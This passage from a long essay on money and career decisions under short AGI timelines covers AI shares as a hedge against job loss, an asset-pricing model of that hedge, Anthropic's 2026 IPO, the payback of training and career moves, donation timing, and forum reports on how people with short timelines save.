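Aschenbrenner's specific predictions are a better test. His essays argued that American AI companies would need natural gas to power their largest data centers, despite their climate pledges. Dubach recounts in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that Meta later ordered ten gas plants for a single planned site. This is evidence that Aschenbrenner understands the industry, but not necessarily that his date for AGI is right.

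The November letter still predicts superintelligence in 2028, as the 2024 essays did, and predicts roughly three years' worth of progress at the 2024 rate in 2027 alone. It also predicts that AI will learn to design chips well enough to destroy Nvidia's advantage, and that more than 400 S&P 500 companies may end up with little value. If these predictions are right, someone who shares this timeline could still lose money by owning Nvidia or a broad index fund.

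### The founder's sincerity

Aschenbrenner has risked his own money on his forecast. His friend Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, told Goldman that the fund was his way of "literally putting my money where my mouth is". But Aschenbrenner was in his early twenties when he started it, so even almost all of his net worth may have been a small sum, and he had decades to earn more. Hedge fund managers also usually keep a share of their investors' profits, so he could gain far more from success than he could lose from failure. For this reason, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) warned readers that he was "not a disinterested party". Some former colleagues told Goldman that he was repackaging hype to attract investors.

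His lenders had left him little choice but to sell to Citadel, so the sale doesn't show that he had stopped believing his forecast. Once the loans were repaid, he could have moved the remaining money into safer investments, but he kept Anthropic as the largest holding and bought more AI shares. That suggests he believes at least that AI companies will grow much faster than other investors expect. He also had a business reason to keep betting on AI, since people had invested in Situational Awareness specifically for that purpose. And many of the same purchases would make sense for someone who expected only that demand for AI would keep growing quickly, so his trades don't show that he expects superintelligence by 2028.

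## Using AI shares as insurance against losing one's job

A worker can hold AI shares as a hedge against losing their job, much as a homeowner buys fire insurance. Homeowners expect to lose money on insurance, because insurers collect more in premiums than they pay in claims. A worker can likewise accept an ordinary or even poor average return if the shares rise when automation ends their wages, whereas a speculator should want the shares only if the average return is good.

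Suppose a worker thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will take their job within a few years. If it does, AI shares rise fivefold. If it doesn't, AI disappoints investors and the shares fall 60%. A dollar in the shares becomes 86 cents on average (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.4), so someone who cared only about the average return would hold cash instead. They would buy the shares only if the chance of the fivefold rise were at least about 13%.

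The worker has more reason to buy. Suppose their savings and benefits would provide only $20,000 a year for three years without a job. With a gamma of 1, a dollar is worth three times as much to them without the job as with it, so the first few shares are worth buying if the chance of a layoff is above about 5%. At 10%, the best amount to move from cash into the shares is about $16,500. That would raise their spending after a layoff to $42,000 a year, but cost them $3,300 a year for three years if they keep the job. With a gamma of 2, the best amount is about $21,000.

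### How demand for insurance raises AI share prices

If many workers buy AI shares as insurance against losing their jobs, their purchases push up the price of those shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models how large this effect could be. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, outlined the theory and designed tests, and AI agents wrote most of the paper.

The model has one *representative household*, the typical investor in listed shares, who lives partly on wages. A separate group of AI owners holds private AI capital. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI. In the main example, a singularity raises the economy's output by 50% but halves the household's share of it, so the household's spending falls by 25% (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32%. Because total dividends also grow by half, AI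 dividends become 3.2 times as large, while other companies' dividends become only 1.2 times as large.

The household values a share by this rule:

price today = the average, over next year's possible outcomes, of 0.96 × (next year's spending ÷ this year's)^(−gamma) × (next year's price + dividend)

The 0.96 reflects impatience. The spending term gives more weight to outcomes where the household has become poorer. Chen sets gamma at 4, so a 25% fall in spending makes each dollar about 3.2 times as valuable. AI shares pay most in the years when the household is poorer, so it bids up their price. The table shows share prices as multiples of yearly dividends.

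| Chance of a leap each year | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio | Ratio if 20% of leaps kill everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Faster dividend growth explains a little of the premium. If a dollar were worth the same to the household before and after a leap, the ratio at 1% would be about 1.2, so most of the premium comes from demand for insurance. The risk of extinction reduces the premium because a household can't benefit from the insurance if it doesn't survive.

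Buyers accept lower returns in exchange for the insurance. At a 1% chance, AI shares in the model return about 7.3% a year on average, including the leaps, while other shares return about 9.9%.

A high price also weakens the protection. If a leap has a 0.1% chance each year, AI share prices more than triple when it comes. At 1%, they rise only about 2.4-fold, because they were already expensive. The illustrative saver's chance of losing their job to AGI is nearly 2% a year over the next decade. If every investor saw a 2% chance of a leap each year, AI shares would cost more than 110 times their dividends under the same equations, and a leap would raise the price only 1.9-fold. So the insurance is a good buy mainly for people who fear automation more than the average investor does.

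Even then, the hedge is incomplete because much of the gain from a leap goes to founders' stakes, unlisted companies and companies nobody has started yet, none of which the household can buy. Chen argues that if it could, it could protect itself fully and most of the premium would disappear. The 25% fall in spending already accounts for the household's gains on listed shares. Chen assumes that figure, so the model helps explain prices but can't be used to work out how many shares an individual should hold.

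The result depends heavily on how much the household loses. If its share of output fell by a third instead of a half, economic growth would make up the whole loss and the household would need no insurance. The market evidence is also thin. Since 2015 the Nasdaq has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500, which fits the theory, but higher profits at technology companies could also explain this. AI shares fell in October and November 2026 while evidence of fast progress accumulated, which would be odd if demand for insurance were the main driver of their price.

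### How large a holding a worker needs

A worker who spends $60,000 a year needs $180,000 to cover three years without a job. If AI shares rise fivefold by the time the job is lost, $36,000 invested in them beforehand is enough. If AI progress falls short of expectations and the shares fall 60%, the worker loses $21,600 but probably still has a job and can rebuild the savings.

The fivefold rise is a generous assumption. Chen's model, with a 1% yearly chance of a leap, gives smaller gains, so the worker would need to hold far more in AI shares.

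| Holding | Value when the job goes | Amount needed for $180,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares in the example | 5 times | $36,000 |
| AI shares in Chen's model | 2.4 times | $75,000 |
| The whole stock market in Chen's model | 1.5 times | $120,000 |
| Cash | unchanged | $180,000 |

Few workers have $75,000 to put into one industry, and many have no savings at all. A smaller holding still helps, as the $16,500 example shows. Call options on a stock index would need less money up front, but they expire, possibly before the worker is laid off.

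Tax is a smaller problem. Selling all $180,000 of shares at once would realize a gain of $144,000, and at a 15% rate the tax would be up to $21,600. An American with no other income who sold a third of the shares each year would probably owe little or nothing.

### When the shares fail to pay

The example works only if the job loss and the rise in the shares occur together. This table shows what happens to the $36,000 if they don't.

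| What happens when the worker loses the job | Value of the shares | Time it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares have risen fivefold | $180,000 | 3 years |
| Other people receive the profits, and the shares are flat | $36,000 | 7 months |
| The shares will rise fivefold, but three years later | $36,000 | 7 months |
| AI shares have just crashed by 60% | $14,400 | under 3 months |

In the second case, the profits go to unlisted firms, customers or governments. A translator who loses clients to cheap machine translation gains almost nothing from it as a customer. If a government taxes the profits and spends the money on unemployed workers, those workers need the shares less, but an American tax is unlikely to help a translator in Portugal.

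The third case, in which the layoff comes before the shares rise, is harder to plan for. A worker who sells shares to cover $5,000 a month will have none left by the eighth month, more than two years before the rise. To keep the shares until then, they would need $180,000 from somewhere else, the same sum the shares were meant to provide. If the holding reaches $180,000 before the layoff, the worker can avoid this problem by selling it and keeping the cash.

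A crash and a layoff can easily coincide. After the dot-com boom, the Nasdaq fell by more than three quarters between 2000 and 2002, and many programmers lost their jobs in the same years. A company that has spent too much on AI may also cut staff to pay for it, even if AI can't do their work.

These failures can make the shares not worth buying. Consider again the worker with a 10% chance of losing their job and a gamma of 1. If the shares rise fivefold in only half of the cases where the worker loses their job, and fall 60% in the other half, the worker is better off buying none and staying in cash. A worker with a gamma of 2 should still buy some shares, but fewer than before.

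### Translators, electricians and AI-lab employees

Translators have a strong case for buying AI shares as a hedge, because their income falls as AI improves and most own nothing that gains value with it. But AI can take most of their work long before AGI arrives, so they are more likely to wait several years between losing their jobs and the shares paying off. They therefore also need a larger cash reserve than most people.

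An electrician who wires data centers has little need for this insurance. If AGI arrived, their job would probably last longer than a translator's. Their pay also depends on the AI boom continuing, so a slump would hurt both their income and their AI shares at the same time.

Employees of AI labs may instead need insurance against AI doing badly. If AI succeeds, their company shares make them rich, even if AI also takes over their work. If investors lose faith in AI, the shares fall, and at the same time the company may cut jobs and other AI companies may stop hiring. Employees who lose their jobs usually also forfeit their unvested shares. Lab employees can protect themselves by selling company stock when possible and buying assets that would hold their value if AI disappointed, such as government bills and shares in companies that have little to do with AI.

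Broad index funds only partly reduce Anthropic employees' exposure to AI. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14% (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*), and Anthropic itself is joining the indexes. An employee who sells Anthropic shares and buys an index fund therefore buys back a small part of what they sold, along with shares in Nvidia and Microsoft.

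### Anthropic's public offering

Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 shows how much of its employees' wealth depends on the company's share price. The offering covered 1.127 billion shares at $83 each and raised about $93.5 billion, of which about $91.6 billion went to the company (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began on November 19. About 5,300 employees reportedly held stock worth $232 billion, an average of nearly $44 million each (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*).

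The table shows what 100,000 shares were worth over the first four days of trading. The price of the first trade is from CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, the first closing price is from Stan (2026), *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, and the prices for November 24 are from Faridi (2026), *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*.

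| | Share price | Value of 100,000 shares |
|---|---|---|
| Offering | $83.00 | $8.3 million |
| First trade, November 19 | $111.50 | $11.2 million |
| Close, November 19 | about $97 | $9.7 million |
| Low, November 24 | $75.61 | $7.6 million |
| Close, November 24 | $81.91 | $8.2 million |

By December 4 the shares had recovered to $91.88, making the holding worth $9.2 million, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026).

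Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. At that day's closing price, the employee in the table would have received $970,000 before tax, enough to spend $60,000 a year for 16 years if AI didn't succeed. The employee would still have held 90,000 shares, keeping most of the gain if AI succeeded. Employees of the chipmaker Cerebras who kept their shares after its offering did badly because the price fell sharply over the next six months, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*.

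Anthropic's seven co-founders each sold about $280 million of stock at the offering price, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). For Dario Amodei, the chief executive, that was less than 2% of the $15.5 billion fortune reported in Fore (2026), *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. A sale this small can make a founder's family financially secure while leaving nearly all the founder's wealth in the company. Fore also reports that Anthropic asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, a possibility that employees who sell nothing should plan for.

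Anthropic's public offering gave translators a more direct hedge against losing their jobs. According to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026), up to 20% of the shares offered went to ordinary investors. But Anthropic was already worth $965 billion in May 2026, before the offering, and outsiders had been able to buy very little of it as its value rose. The offering also covered only about 6% of the company. In Chen's model, these limits make the hedge incomplete.

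The company's legal form adds another risk. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board. If AGI made Anthropic enormously profitable, the board might decide to share the gains with the public. That could be good for the world, but it could also leave the shares a translator bought as insurance worth less than expected.

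Anthropic's first weeks of trading also show the risk of relying on one company. A worker who bought at the first trade had lost 27% by the close on November 24. On November 23, Nvidia jumped nearly 30% and led a broad rally in AI shares, but Anthropic missed out, as BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) reports.

### Other ways to insure a salary

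Cash is the only holding that provides protection in every case in the table of failures. It doesn't grow when AI succeeds, so covering three years takes the full $180,000. Most workers would do best to build up several months of cash first and treat AI shares as protection against a longer loss of income. A broad index fund requires less money than cash for the same protection. It requires more than AI shares, but it can gain even if the profits go to companies nobody expected.

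Unlike AI shares, retraining can prevent the loss of income instead of compensating for it. It also suits people who have no savings to invest. But a course takes time and money now, and AI may replace workers in the new occupation too.

Public insurance helps people who can't afford to buy their own. American unemployment benefits usually last 26 weeks at most and replace about half of an average worker's wages, and a smaller share for high earners. These benefits suit someone who will soon find a similar job, but a translator whose profession has shrunk needs years of support, or payments that top up a lower wage in a new job.

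In Chen's model, a tax on AI owners could protect a household much more than private hedging does. Suppose the government takes 30% of what the owners would otherwise spend after a leap and wastes 27% of the revenue. In the main example, the household's spending would rise by about 5% instead of falling by 25%. A much larger leap might increase output tenfold but leave the household with a twentieth of its former share, so that its spending halves. The same tax would then raise its spending to 3.5 times its level before the leap, because the growth in output would far outweigh the waste.

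Such a tax would also lower AI share prices, because people would no longer need the shares as insurance. A worker who had paid a high price for them would lose on the shares but gain from the payments.

The model also gives a reason people without insurance might want to stop AI. In one example, a very cautious household (gamma of 10) would permanently give up 1% of its spending to prevent a leap that has a 70% chance of making the household richer. Chen warns in the preface that the general result behind this example is wrong as written and holds only without extinction risk.

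Another approach is to give everyone AI shares before AGI arrives. In 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed that large American companies contribute 2.5% of their value in shares each year to a fund that would pay every adult citizen. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offering price, so its yearly contribution would be roughly $140 per adult. Alaska already has a similar fund, financed by oil money, that often pays each resident between $1,000 and $2,000 a year.

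Payments of that size can't replace a salary, but they would rise with AI profits, as a hedge should. A national fund could also take shares from companies before they went public, which would fill some of the gap that Chen describes, and it would cover workers who have nothing to invest. The hedge would still fail if the profits went to foreign companies or customers, and workers can't count on a fund until a government creates one.

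## Choosing training, jobs and the timing of donations

Training, career moves and donations are also investments. Each takes money or time now and brings a benefit later, and AGI might arrive before the benefit does.

### When training pays for itself

Suppose a worker earns $60,000 a year and takes a course that costs two years' pay, or $120,000, in fees and lost wages. Afterward they earn 25% more, an extra $15,000 a year, so they need eight years in the better-paid job to break even, or about ten and a half if they discount future money at 5% a year.

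AI could remove the job before then. If the chance of this is h each year, the job has a (1 − h)^t chance of lasting t years. Adding up these chances over a career gives the average number of years at the higher pay. The table shows this average for someone with 30 working years left after the course, assuming they gain nothing from the training once the job is gone.

| Yearly chance that AI removes the job | Average years at higher pay | Average gain | Average gain, discounted at 5% |
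|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | $330,000 | $111,000 |
| 2% | 22.3 | $214,000 | $63,000 |
| 5% | 14.9 | $104,000 | $15,000 |
| 10% | 8.6 | $9,000 | −$31,000 |
| 20% | 4.0 | −$60,000 | −$72,000 |

The course no longer pays for itself once the yearly chance of the job ending passes about 11%, or about 6% with discounting. A 6% yearly chance gives the job an even chance of lasting 11 years, which is not an extreme forecast.

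The illustrative saver, who sees a 60% chance of AGI within ten years and 85% within thirty, should probably not take the two-year course for the money. Extinction or abundance would make the raise useless, just as job loss would. If the course started today, this saver would get an average of nine and a half years at higher pay. After discounting, these are worth 5.4 years, well short of the eight the course needs to pay for itself. Short courses are much safer. One that takes three months and raises pay by 10% pays for itself in two and a half years.

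Training can also be worthwhile without a raise if AI will take longer to replace the new job than the old one. Suppose a worker's current job has a 10% chance of disappearing each year, and two unpaid years of training lead to an equally paid job with a 5% chance. If nobody hires the worker again once either job is gone, the worker would earn an average of 8.7 years' wages over the next 32 years by staying and 13.5 by retraining. Retraining is still worth more after discounting future wages at 5% a year, but it is hard to know which jobs will last.

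### People who learn that they will die young

Huntington's disease gives some evidence of how people respond to a shorter working life. It is an incurable brain disorder that usually appears between the ages of 30 and 50 and kills within about 20 years. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it.

Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, compared people who had the same initial risk of carrying the Huntington's disease mutation, some of whom had inherited it and some of whom had not. Chance decides which children inherit the mutation, so family background is unlikely to explain the differences between the two groups. The carriers completed less education and less job training. College attendance had an elasticity of about 1.0 with respect to life expectancy, so a 10% shorter life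 expectancy went with about 10% less attendance. An earlier version of the paper gave an elasticity of only 0.40 for completing college.

So people do train less when they expect less time to use the training, as the payback calculation predicts. But the comparison with AGI is loose. Some carriers may have stopped studying because early symptoms made it harder. AGI could also lower the value of a degree for everyone, which the disease does not do. And a worker who loses a career at 45 still needs an income at 70, while a carrier who dies at 55 does not.

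The biggest difference is that a genetic test can tell people whether they carry the mutation, but no test can tell them when AGI will arrive. People at risk of Huntington's who haven't taken the test are therefore a closer match for someone with a short timeline. *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2012), a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of another study by the same three researchers, reports that untested people greatly underestimated their own risk. Many preferred not to know. Similarly, people who give AGI a 50% chance in the abstract may continue a long degree because they don't fully apply that estimate to their own lives.

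### Working for pay or stock

Someone who fears that AGI will eliminate most jobs has reason to earn as much as possible while employers still pay for human work. This follows from Trammell and Patel's argument that people without capital may lose the chance to earn any, and it fits Benjamin Todd's advice to build up substantial savings. The reasoning assumes that AGI will end most wages but leave private property intact, and that there will be little public support. A long degree looks especially bad under these assumptions, because the student gives up wages in what may be the last well-paid years.

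Joining an AI company could bring in much more. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) recalls that people worried about AI safety advised him to get a job at Anthropic for the stock. He didn't, and he writes that doing so would have paid off well. But he is judging the advice after Anthropic's value has risen more than a hundredfold. Another hundredfold rise would make the company worth more than the world produces in a year. New employees can still expect high pay, but like other investors, they will get rich from the stock only if the boom is bigger than its price already reflects.

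Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 without any of its stock, because he had been there for four months and employees' shares start to vest after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He thought pressure to race would lead the labs to cut corners on oversight, and that their models were becoming harder to monitor. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

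Coxon, who was 27, said he was leaving the industry altogether, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Fortune (2026) counts his resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated departure or mass statement from the leading labs since 2023. His reasons depend on the labs being dangerous enough that he shouldn't help them build stronger models, however well they pay, and not on a precise date for AGI.

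### Moving into AI safety

*Why AGI could be here soon*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, recommends that people who can help reduce the risks from AGI try to do so. It suggests that those with some work experience spend 20 to 200 hours reading and meeting people in the field, then apply for jobs. Most of the jobs aren't technical. Todd, a co-founder of the nonprofit, said in a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that many organizations are short of managers, accountants and other operations staff, and that people can move into such roles within a couple of months.

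This advice assumes that AGI is near enough to be urgent but far enough away for a newcomer to contribute. It also assumes that the outcome is still open, since safety work achieves little if disaster is certain or was never likely. Todd describes three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and doesn't think everyone should plan around the earliest. A senior official can influence policy now, while a new graduate may be more useful after a few years of experience. The guide similarly advises people under 24 to focus on building skills and people over 30 to focus on using the skills they have.

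The guide also says that spending a year to become 30% more productive is probably worthwhile, because unusually good chances to help will continue for one to ten years after AGI, giving a working window of four to 15 years. The claim holds for most of that range. With 15 years available, a year of training leaves 14 years at 1.3 times the output, equivalent to 18.2 years of work without training. With only four years available, it leaves three, equivalent to 3.9, which is slightly less than working all four years without training.

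Joshua Clymer left Columbia University in the second year of a mathematics and computer science degree and went to work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. He thought AI would very probably replace most jobs within two decades, and he wanted to help prevent a catastrophe while the work still existed. "Get your degree — that's good advice 10 years ago," he said in Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023). He had also told a friend still in school, "You're not going to have a computer science job."

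That warning was premature for someone about to graduate. AI has taken over many programming tasks, but programmers still have jobs in 2026. Clymer's own decision is easier to justify because he already had an offer of work he considered urgent. A student without such an offer would be giving up the degree for much less.

### Whether to leave for hands-on work

Many people expect AI to replace office workers long before it replaces plumbers. Todd told Qureshi that this is a good reason to learn a trade only for people who were already undecided between a trade and college. A student who could become a consultant would give up a lot of pay now for an advantage that may take years to appear.

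Suppose the consultant earns $100,000 and the plumber $60,000, and AI cuts the consultant's pay by 5% a year while the plumber's rises by 3%. The plumber's annual pay overtakes the consultant's after a little over six years, but the plumber takes about 14 years to catch up in total earnings. Someone who expects consulting jobs to vanish in three years should still prefer plumbing. So the advice makes sense only for someone who expects AI to take over office work quickly but robots to remain clumsy for a long time.

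Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an Anthropic researcher, would be surprised if robots still couldn't carry out physical laboratory experiments in 10 to 15 years. Plumbing is less predictable than laboratory work, but an apprentice who starts at 20 needs the trade to last for decades.

Leaving an exposed profession too early can also be expensive. Todd points out that radiologists spend only about a third of their time analyzing images, so software that reads scans has made them more productive without replacing them. Their average pay in the United States is about $500,000. Cash machines halved the number of staff a bank branch needed, but banks opened more branches and employed more tellers for another 20 years, until smartphones reduced the need for branches.

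These cases are a poor guide to what happens after AGI, which could do the other two thirds of a radiologist's job as well. But Todd cites a model from Epoch AI in which wages rise tenfold even after AGI arrives and crash only years later, once businesses have fully adopted it. He recommends moving between skills as their value changes instead of looking for one that AI will never match. For example, a programmer could learn to review AI-written code and later move into a job that depends on personal relationships.

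### Keeping to ordinary plans

Sohl-Dickstein thinks people who expect AGI soon should be wary of conventional careers. In a June 2026 talk at Stanford, which Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026) transcribes in Chinese, he described a graduate student who thought AGI might arrive within three years. A few minutes later the student was planning to finish a PhD, take a postdoctoral job and then apply to become a professor. Sohl-Dickstein saw an obvious contradiction and argued that if AI is about to transform society, the traditional safe choice may not reduce the risk, and the student could miss something better by taking it.

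The contradiction may be smaller than it looks. The student gives up nothing by planning to become a professor, and can drop the plan if AGI arrives. The decision to make now is how to spend the next three years. If the student could earn $200,000 a year in industry instead of a $45,000 stipend, three more years of the PhD would mean giving up $465,000 in income. That is a bad financial investment if the professorship never comes, but it might be a good way to spend three years for someone who loves the research.

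Sohl-Dickstein warns that a student could choose a project, spend two years on it, and then see somebody beat the result with a single prompt to the latest model. He prefers research that benefits from better AI, such as modeling the weather or finding new materials, and research on AI itself, including its safety.

Keeping to ordinary plans makes most sense for people who think AGI is far off, or who would lose little by following those plans if it does arrive. 80,000 Hours says finishing college can be a useful detour even if AGI might be three to five years away, and advises everyone to have a backup plan in case it takes much longer. A student with one year left gets the whole degree by paying for one more year, so finishing is far easier to justify than starting.

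Starting a degree is also risky if AI removes junior jobs first. Newton (2026), in *How AI agents "radicalized" a top Meta exec into quitting her job*, reports that Clara Shih, a senior executive, left Meta because she expects AI to displace junior jobs soon and wanted to do something about it. A new graduate who can't get a first job may never earn back the cost of the degree, even if experienced people in the same profession keep working.

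Parents have to make decisions about education the furthest in advance. In 2023 Sharon Korinek and her husband Anton, an economist who studies AI, weren't saving for college for their children, then 8 and 6. "Our kids aren't going to college," Sharon Korinek told Marketplace. The younger child will reach college age around 2035, and the Korineks may well be right that a degree will be worth little by then. But they could have kept the option open by putting the money they would have saved for college into an ordinary account.

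### Giving now or investing to give later

Some donors with short timelines think both extreme outcomes favor giving now, because there will be nobody to help in 2040 if AGI kills everyone, and nobody who needs help if it makes everyone rich. In support of the second point, 80,000 Hours suggests that if the world economy grew a hundredfold, spending on international aid and welfare would probably grow by about as much. A donation saved until then would therefore make almost no difference.

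Donors may want to wait because AGI could leave billions of people without incomes while investments grow quickly. A donor who had kept the money could then give more to people who needed it more. Donors who care about animals have another reason to keep some money back, because AGI could make people rich without improving conditions on farms.

The illustrative saver's forecast can show how strong this reply is. Suppose a donor is deciding whether to give $1,000 today or invest it for ten years and then give it, and that without AGI both choices would do equal good, because the benefits of early help also grow over time. After ten years, there is a 40% chance that AGI hasn't arrived and an 18% chance that it has caused mass job loss. In the remaining 42% of cases, the delayed gift does little or no good. Waiting is better only if the invested money would do more than about 3.3 times as much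 good after mass job loss as it would without AGI (0.40 + 0.18 × 3.3 ≈ 1).

Donors could do more good by investing their money and giving it later. If AGI turned each invested dollar into $10 instead of $1.63, the gift would pay for about six times as much help, which would justify waiting even if the recipients were no poorer than poor people are now. With ordinary returns, waiting would be justified only if the recipients were in much greater need. If governments supported everyone who lost a job, there would be little reason to wait, so the public support a donor expects matters as much here as it does for retirement saving.

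The best timing also depends on the cause. A mosquito net given this year can protect a child from malaria this year, and the donor can't buy that protection later. By contrast, 80,000 Hours advises delaying projects that advanced AI could do better in five to ten years, which might include some slow medical research.

Donations for AI safety have to arrive early enough to affect how companies and governments handle AGI. Todd said that METR, which measures AI capabilities, had about 30 potentially valuable projects but only enough staff for one or two each quarter. At that rate, the projects would take roughly four to eight years, which is too long if the AI Futures Project is right about AGI arriving in 2027. Donating now can speed up this work only if METR can find suitable people to hire.

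Donors who might lose their jobs also have to decide how firmly to commit the money. In the United States, a *donor-advised fund* lets them take a tax deduction now and choose the charities later, but they can't take the money back. If they keep it in an ordinary account, they don't get the immediate deduction, but they can still use the money to pay rent.

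## What people with short timelines do with their money

No one appears to have published a survey that asks people both when they expect AGI and what they save, owe or invest. Researchers who collect AGI forecasts don't ask about finances, and those who survey people about money ask whether they worry about AI but not when they expect AGI. Most of the evidence on how people with short timelines handle money comes from internet forums and a few interviews. Researchers have better data on Americans who feared nuclear war, though that is a different danger.

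### Surveys about AI and saving

The closest evidence is the Boston Fed's survey of workers' fears about AI. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations about Saving* (Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler, 2026) analyzes two rounds of the survey, which drew on a nationally representative panel of about 1,300 American heads of household. In December 2024, 11% of the workers in the panel expected to save a smaller share of their earnings over the next year. A year later, 21% did. After adjusting for income, age and other differences, the economists found that workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save less.

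This is surprising, because workers who fear a layoff have good reason to save more while still employed. Money troubles may explain it. In 2025, 35% of workers who could no longer afford what they had bought the year before expected to save less, compared with 11% of those who still could.

The finding also depends on at most 130 respondents, the roughly 10% of workers who feared for their own job in 2025. They reported plans, which they may not have carried out. The economists also defined saving as income that people neither spend nor invest, so a worker who stopped adding to a savings account and bought AI shares as insurance against a layoff could count as saving less.

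Worry about AI is more common in an October 2026 survey by TIAA, a company that manages retirement savings. According to Fore's *Just a few years into working, Gen Z is already the most anxious generation* (2026), 51% of Gen Z think AI threatens their ability to save for retirement, against 40% nationally. In addition, 42% of Gen Z were at least "very" concerned that AI might damage their careers or lower their pay before retirement, compared with 33% of millennials and 28% of older generations.

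People can have these worries without having short timelines. An accountant might expect AI to hold down accountants' pay for the next thirty years but think AGI will never arrive. That accountant has a reason to save more now, because they expect an ordinary retirement with less money. In the TIAA survey, 59% of Gen Z fear running out of money before they die, and 47% say retirement planning doesn't allow enough for longer lives. Soares, who according to Gioino hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade, instead worries about dying too soon.

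After Musk said that AI would make retirement saving irrelevant, a Business Insider newsletter asked its readers whether they would stop saving. Business Insider's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?* reports that about 94% of the roughly 200 people who replied would keep saving, while 6% would let AI take care of their future. Readers who choose to answer such a question are unlikely to be typical. Their answers also don't show how soon they expect AGI, since someone can reject Musk's prediction and still think AGI is near.

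A Swedish survey has the reverse problem, because it asked what people expected from AI but not how they saved. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports answers from 1,026 people, about a quarter of those invited, collected between June and October 2024. The survey asked whether AI would greatly increase unemployment, greatly improve living standards, do every job as well as humans, or become superintelligent and escape human control. People who answered yes then estimated when. These questions come close to separating job loss, abundance and extinction. A question about pension contributions could have shown whether Swedes who expected these changes soon were saving differently.

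### Researchers' pensions and other first-hand accounts

The 2024 forum post *No one in my org puts money in their pension* recounts a conversation at a London party in the summer of 2022. An AI safety researcher told the post's author that nobody at the researcher's workplace took more than the minimum pension, because they all doubted they would need it. The claim is secondhand, and the post's author reconstructed the conversation from memory, describing that memory as "so so".

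The title also exaggerates what the researcher said. British employers have to enroll most workers in a pension, and the legal minimum contribution, including the employer's share, is 8% of earnings between about £6,000 and £50,000. Colleagues earning £50,000 would still have had about £3,500 a year going into their pensions unless they had opted out. They may also have been saving in other accounts, and the researcher had no particular reason to mention those at a party.

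Two people replied to the post that they still pay into their pensions. A third joked that anyone working to prevent a global catastrophe could think of a pension as a performance bonus. A fourth, apparently Australian, regretted every dollar in their retirement fund. They had just become convinced that AGI would come soon, mainly because of Google's Gemini 1.5 model and to a lesser extent because of OpenAI's video generator Sora. But Australian employers have to keep contributing to their workers' retirement funds.

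Other forum users described their own decisions in *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, a discussion that began before GPT-4 came out in March 2023. One person had opted out of workplace pensions. Another used to aim to save 70% of their income and was now happy with 30% to 50%. A third still saved for retirement but spent more freely. Most of the others wrote about their mental health, careers or plans for children and did not mention saving.

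A larger discussion from 2022, *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, drew more varied answers. One former early-retirement enthusiast, who had made great sacrifices to save as much as possible, now spent more. Another had cut their 401(k) contributions, because they couldn't touch the money for almost four decades, and put more into near-term investments. A third was buying shares in AI companies.

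Several people in that discussion kept saving because they could imagine needing the money. A young doctor in India thought AGI would either "fix everything or kill us all", but stayed careful with money in case many years of mass unemployment came first. Someone who gave a good outcome a 94% chance thought a broad index fund could still be useful if AI went well, shares kept their value and governments paid little support. Another person kept working toward early retirement, partly because savings made them less anxious, but was also planning a trip to Thailand they had been putting off.

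The table covers 13 people in five discussions who described what they do, or plan to do, with their savings. One, who replied to Annapurna, had become more careful with money. Another, a computer science student who commented on Denkenberger's post, planned to buy AI shares as a hedge against job automation "as soon as I have money to save".

| Discussion | Saves less | Still saves, but spends more | Still saves | More careful with money | Invests differently |
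|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to the pension post | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Annapurna | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *How much money should we be saving for retirement* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The count leaves out people who only gave advice, such as one who suggested taking out a mortgage or other loan before the singularity. It also leaves out one person who had made "medium-sized changes" to their savings without describing them, and two who worried less about retirement saving or saw no point in planning for it but didn't say what they had changed. Including those two would bring the first column to five out of 15.

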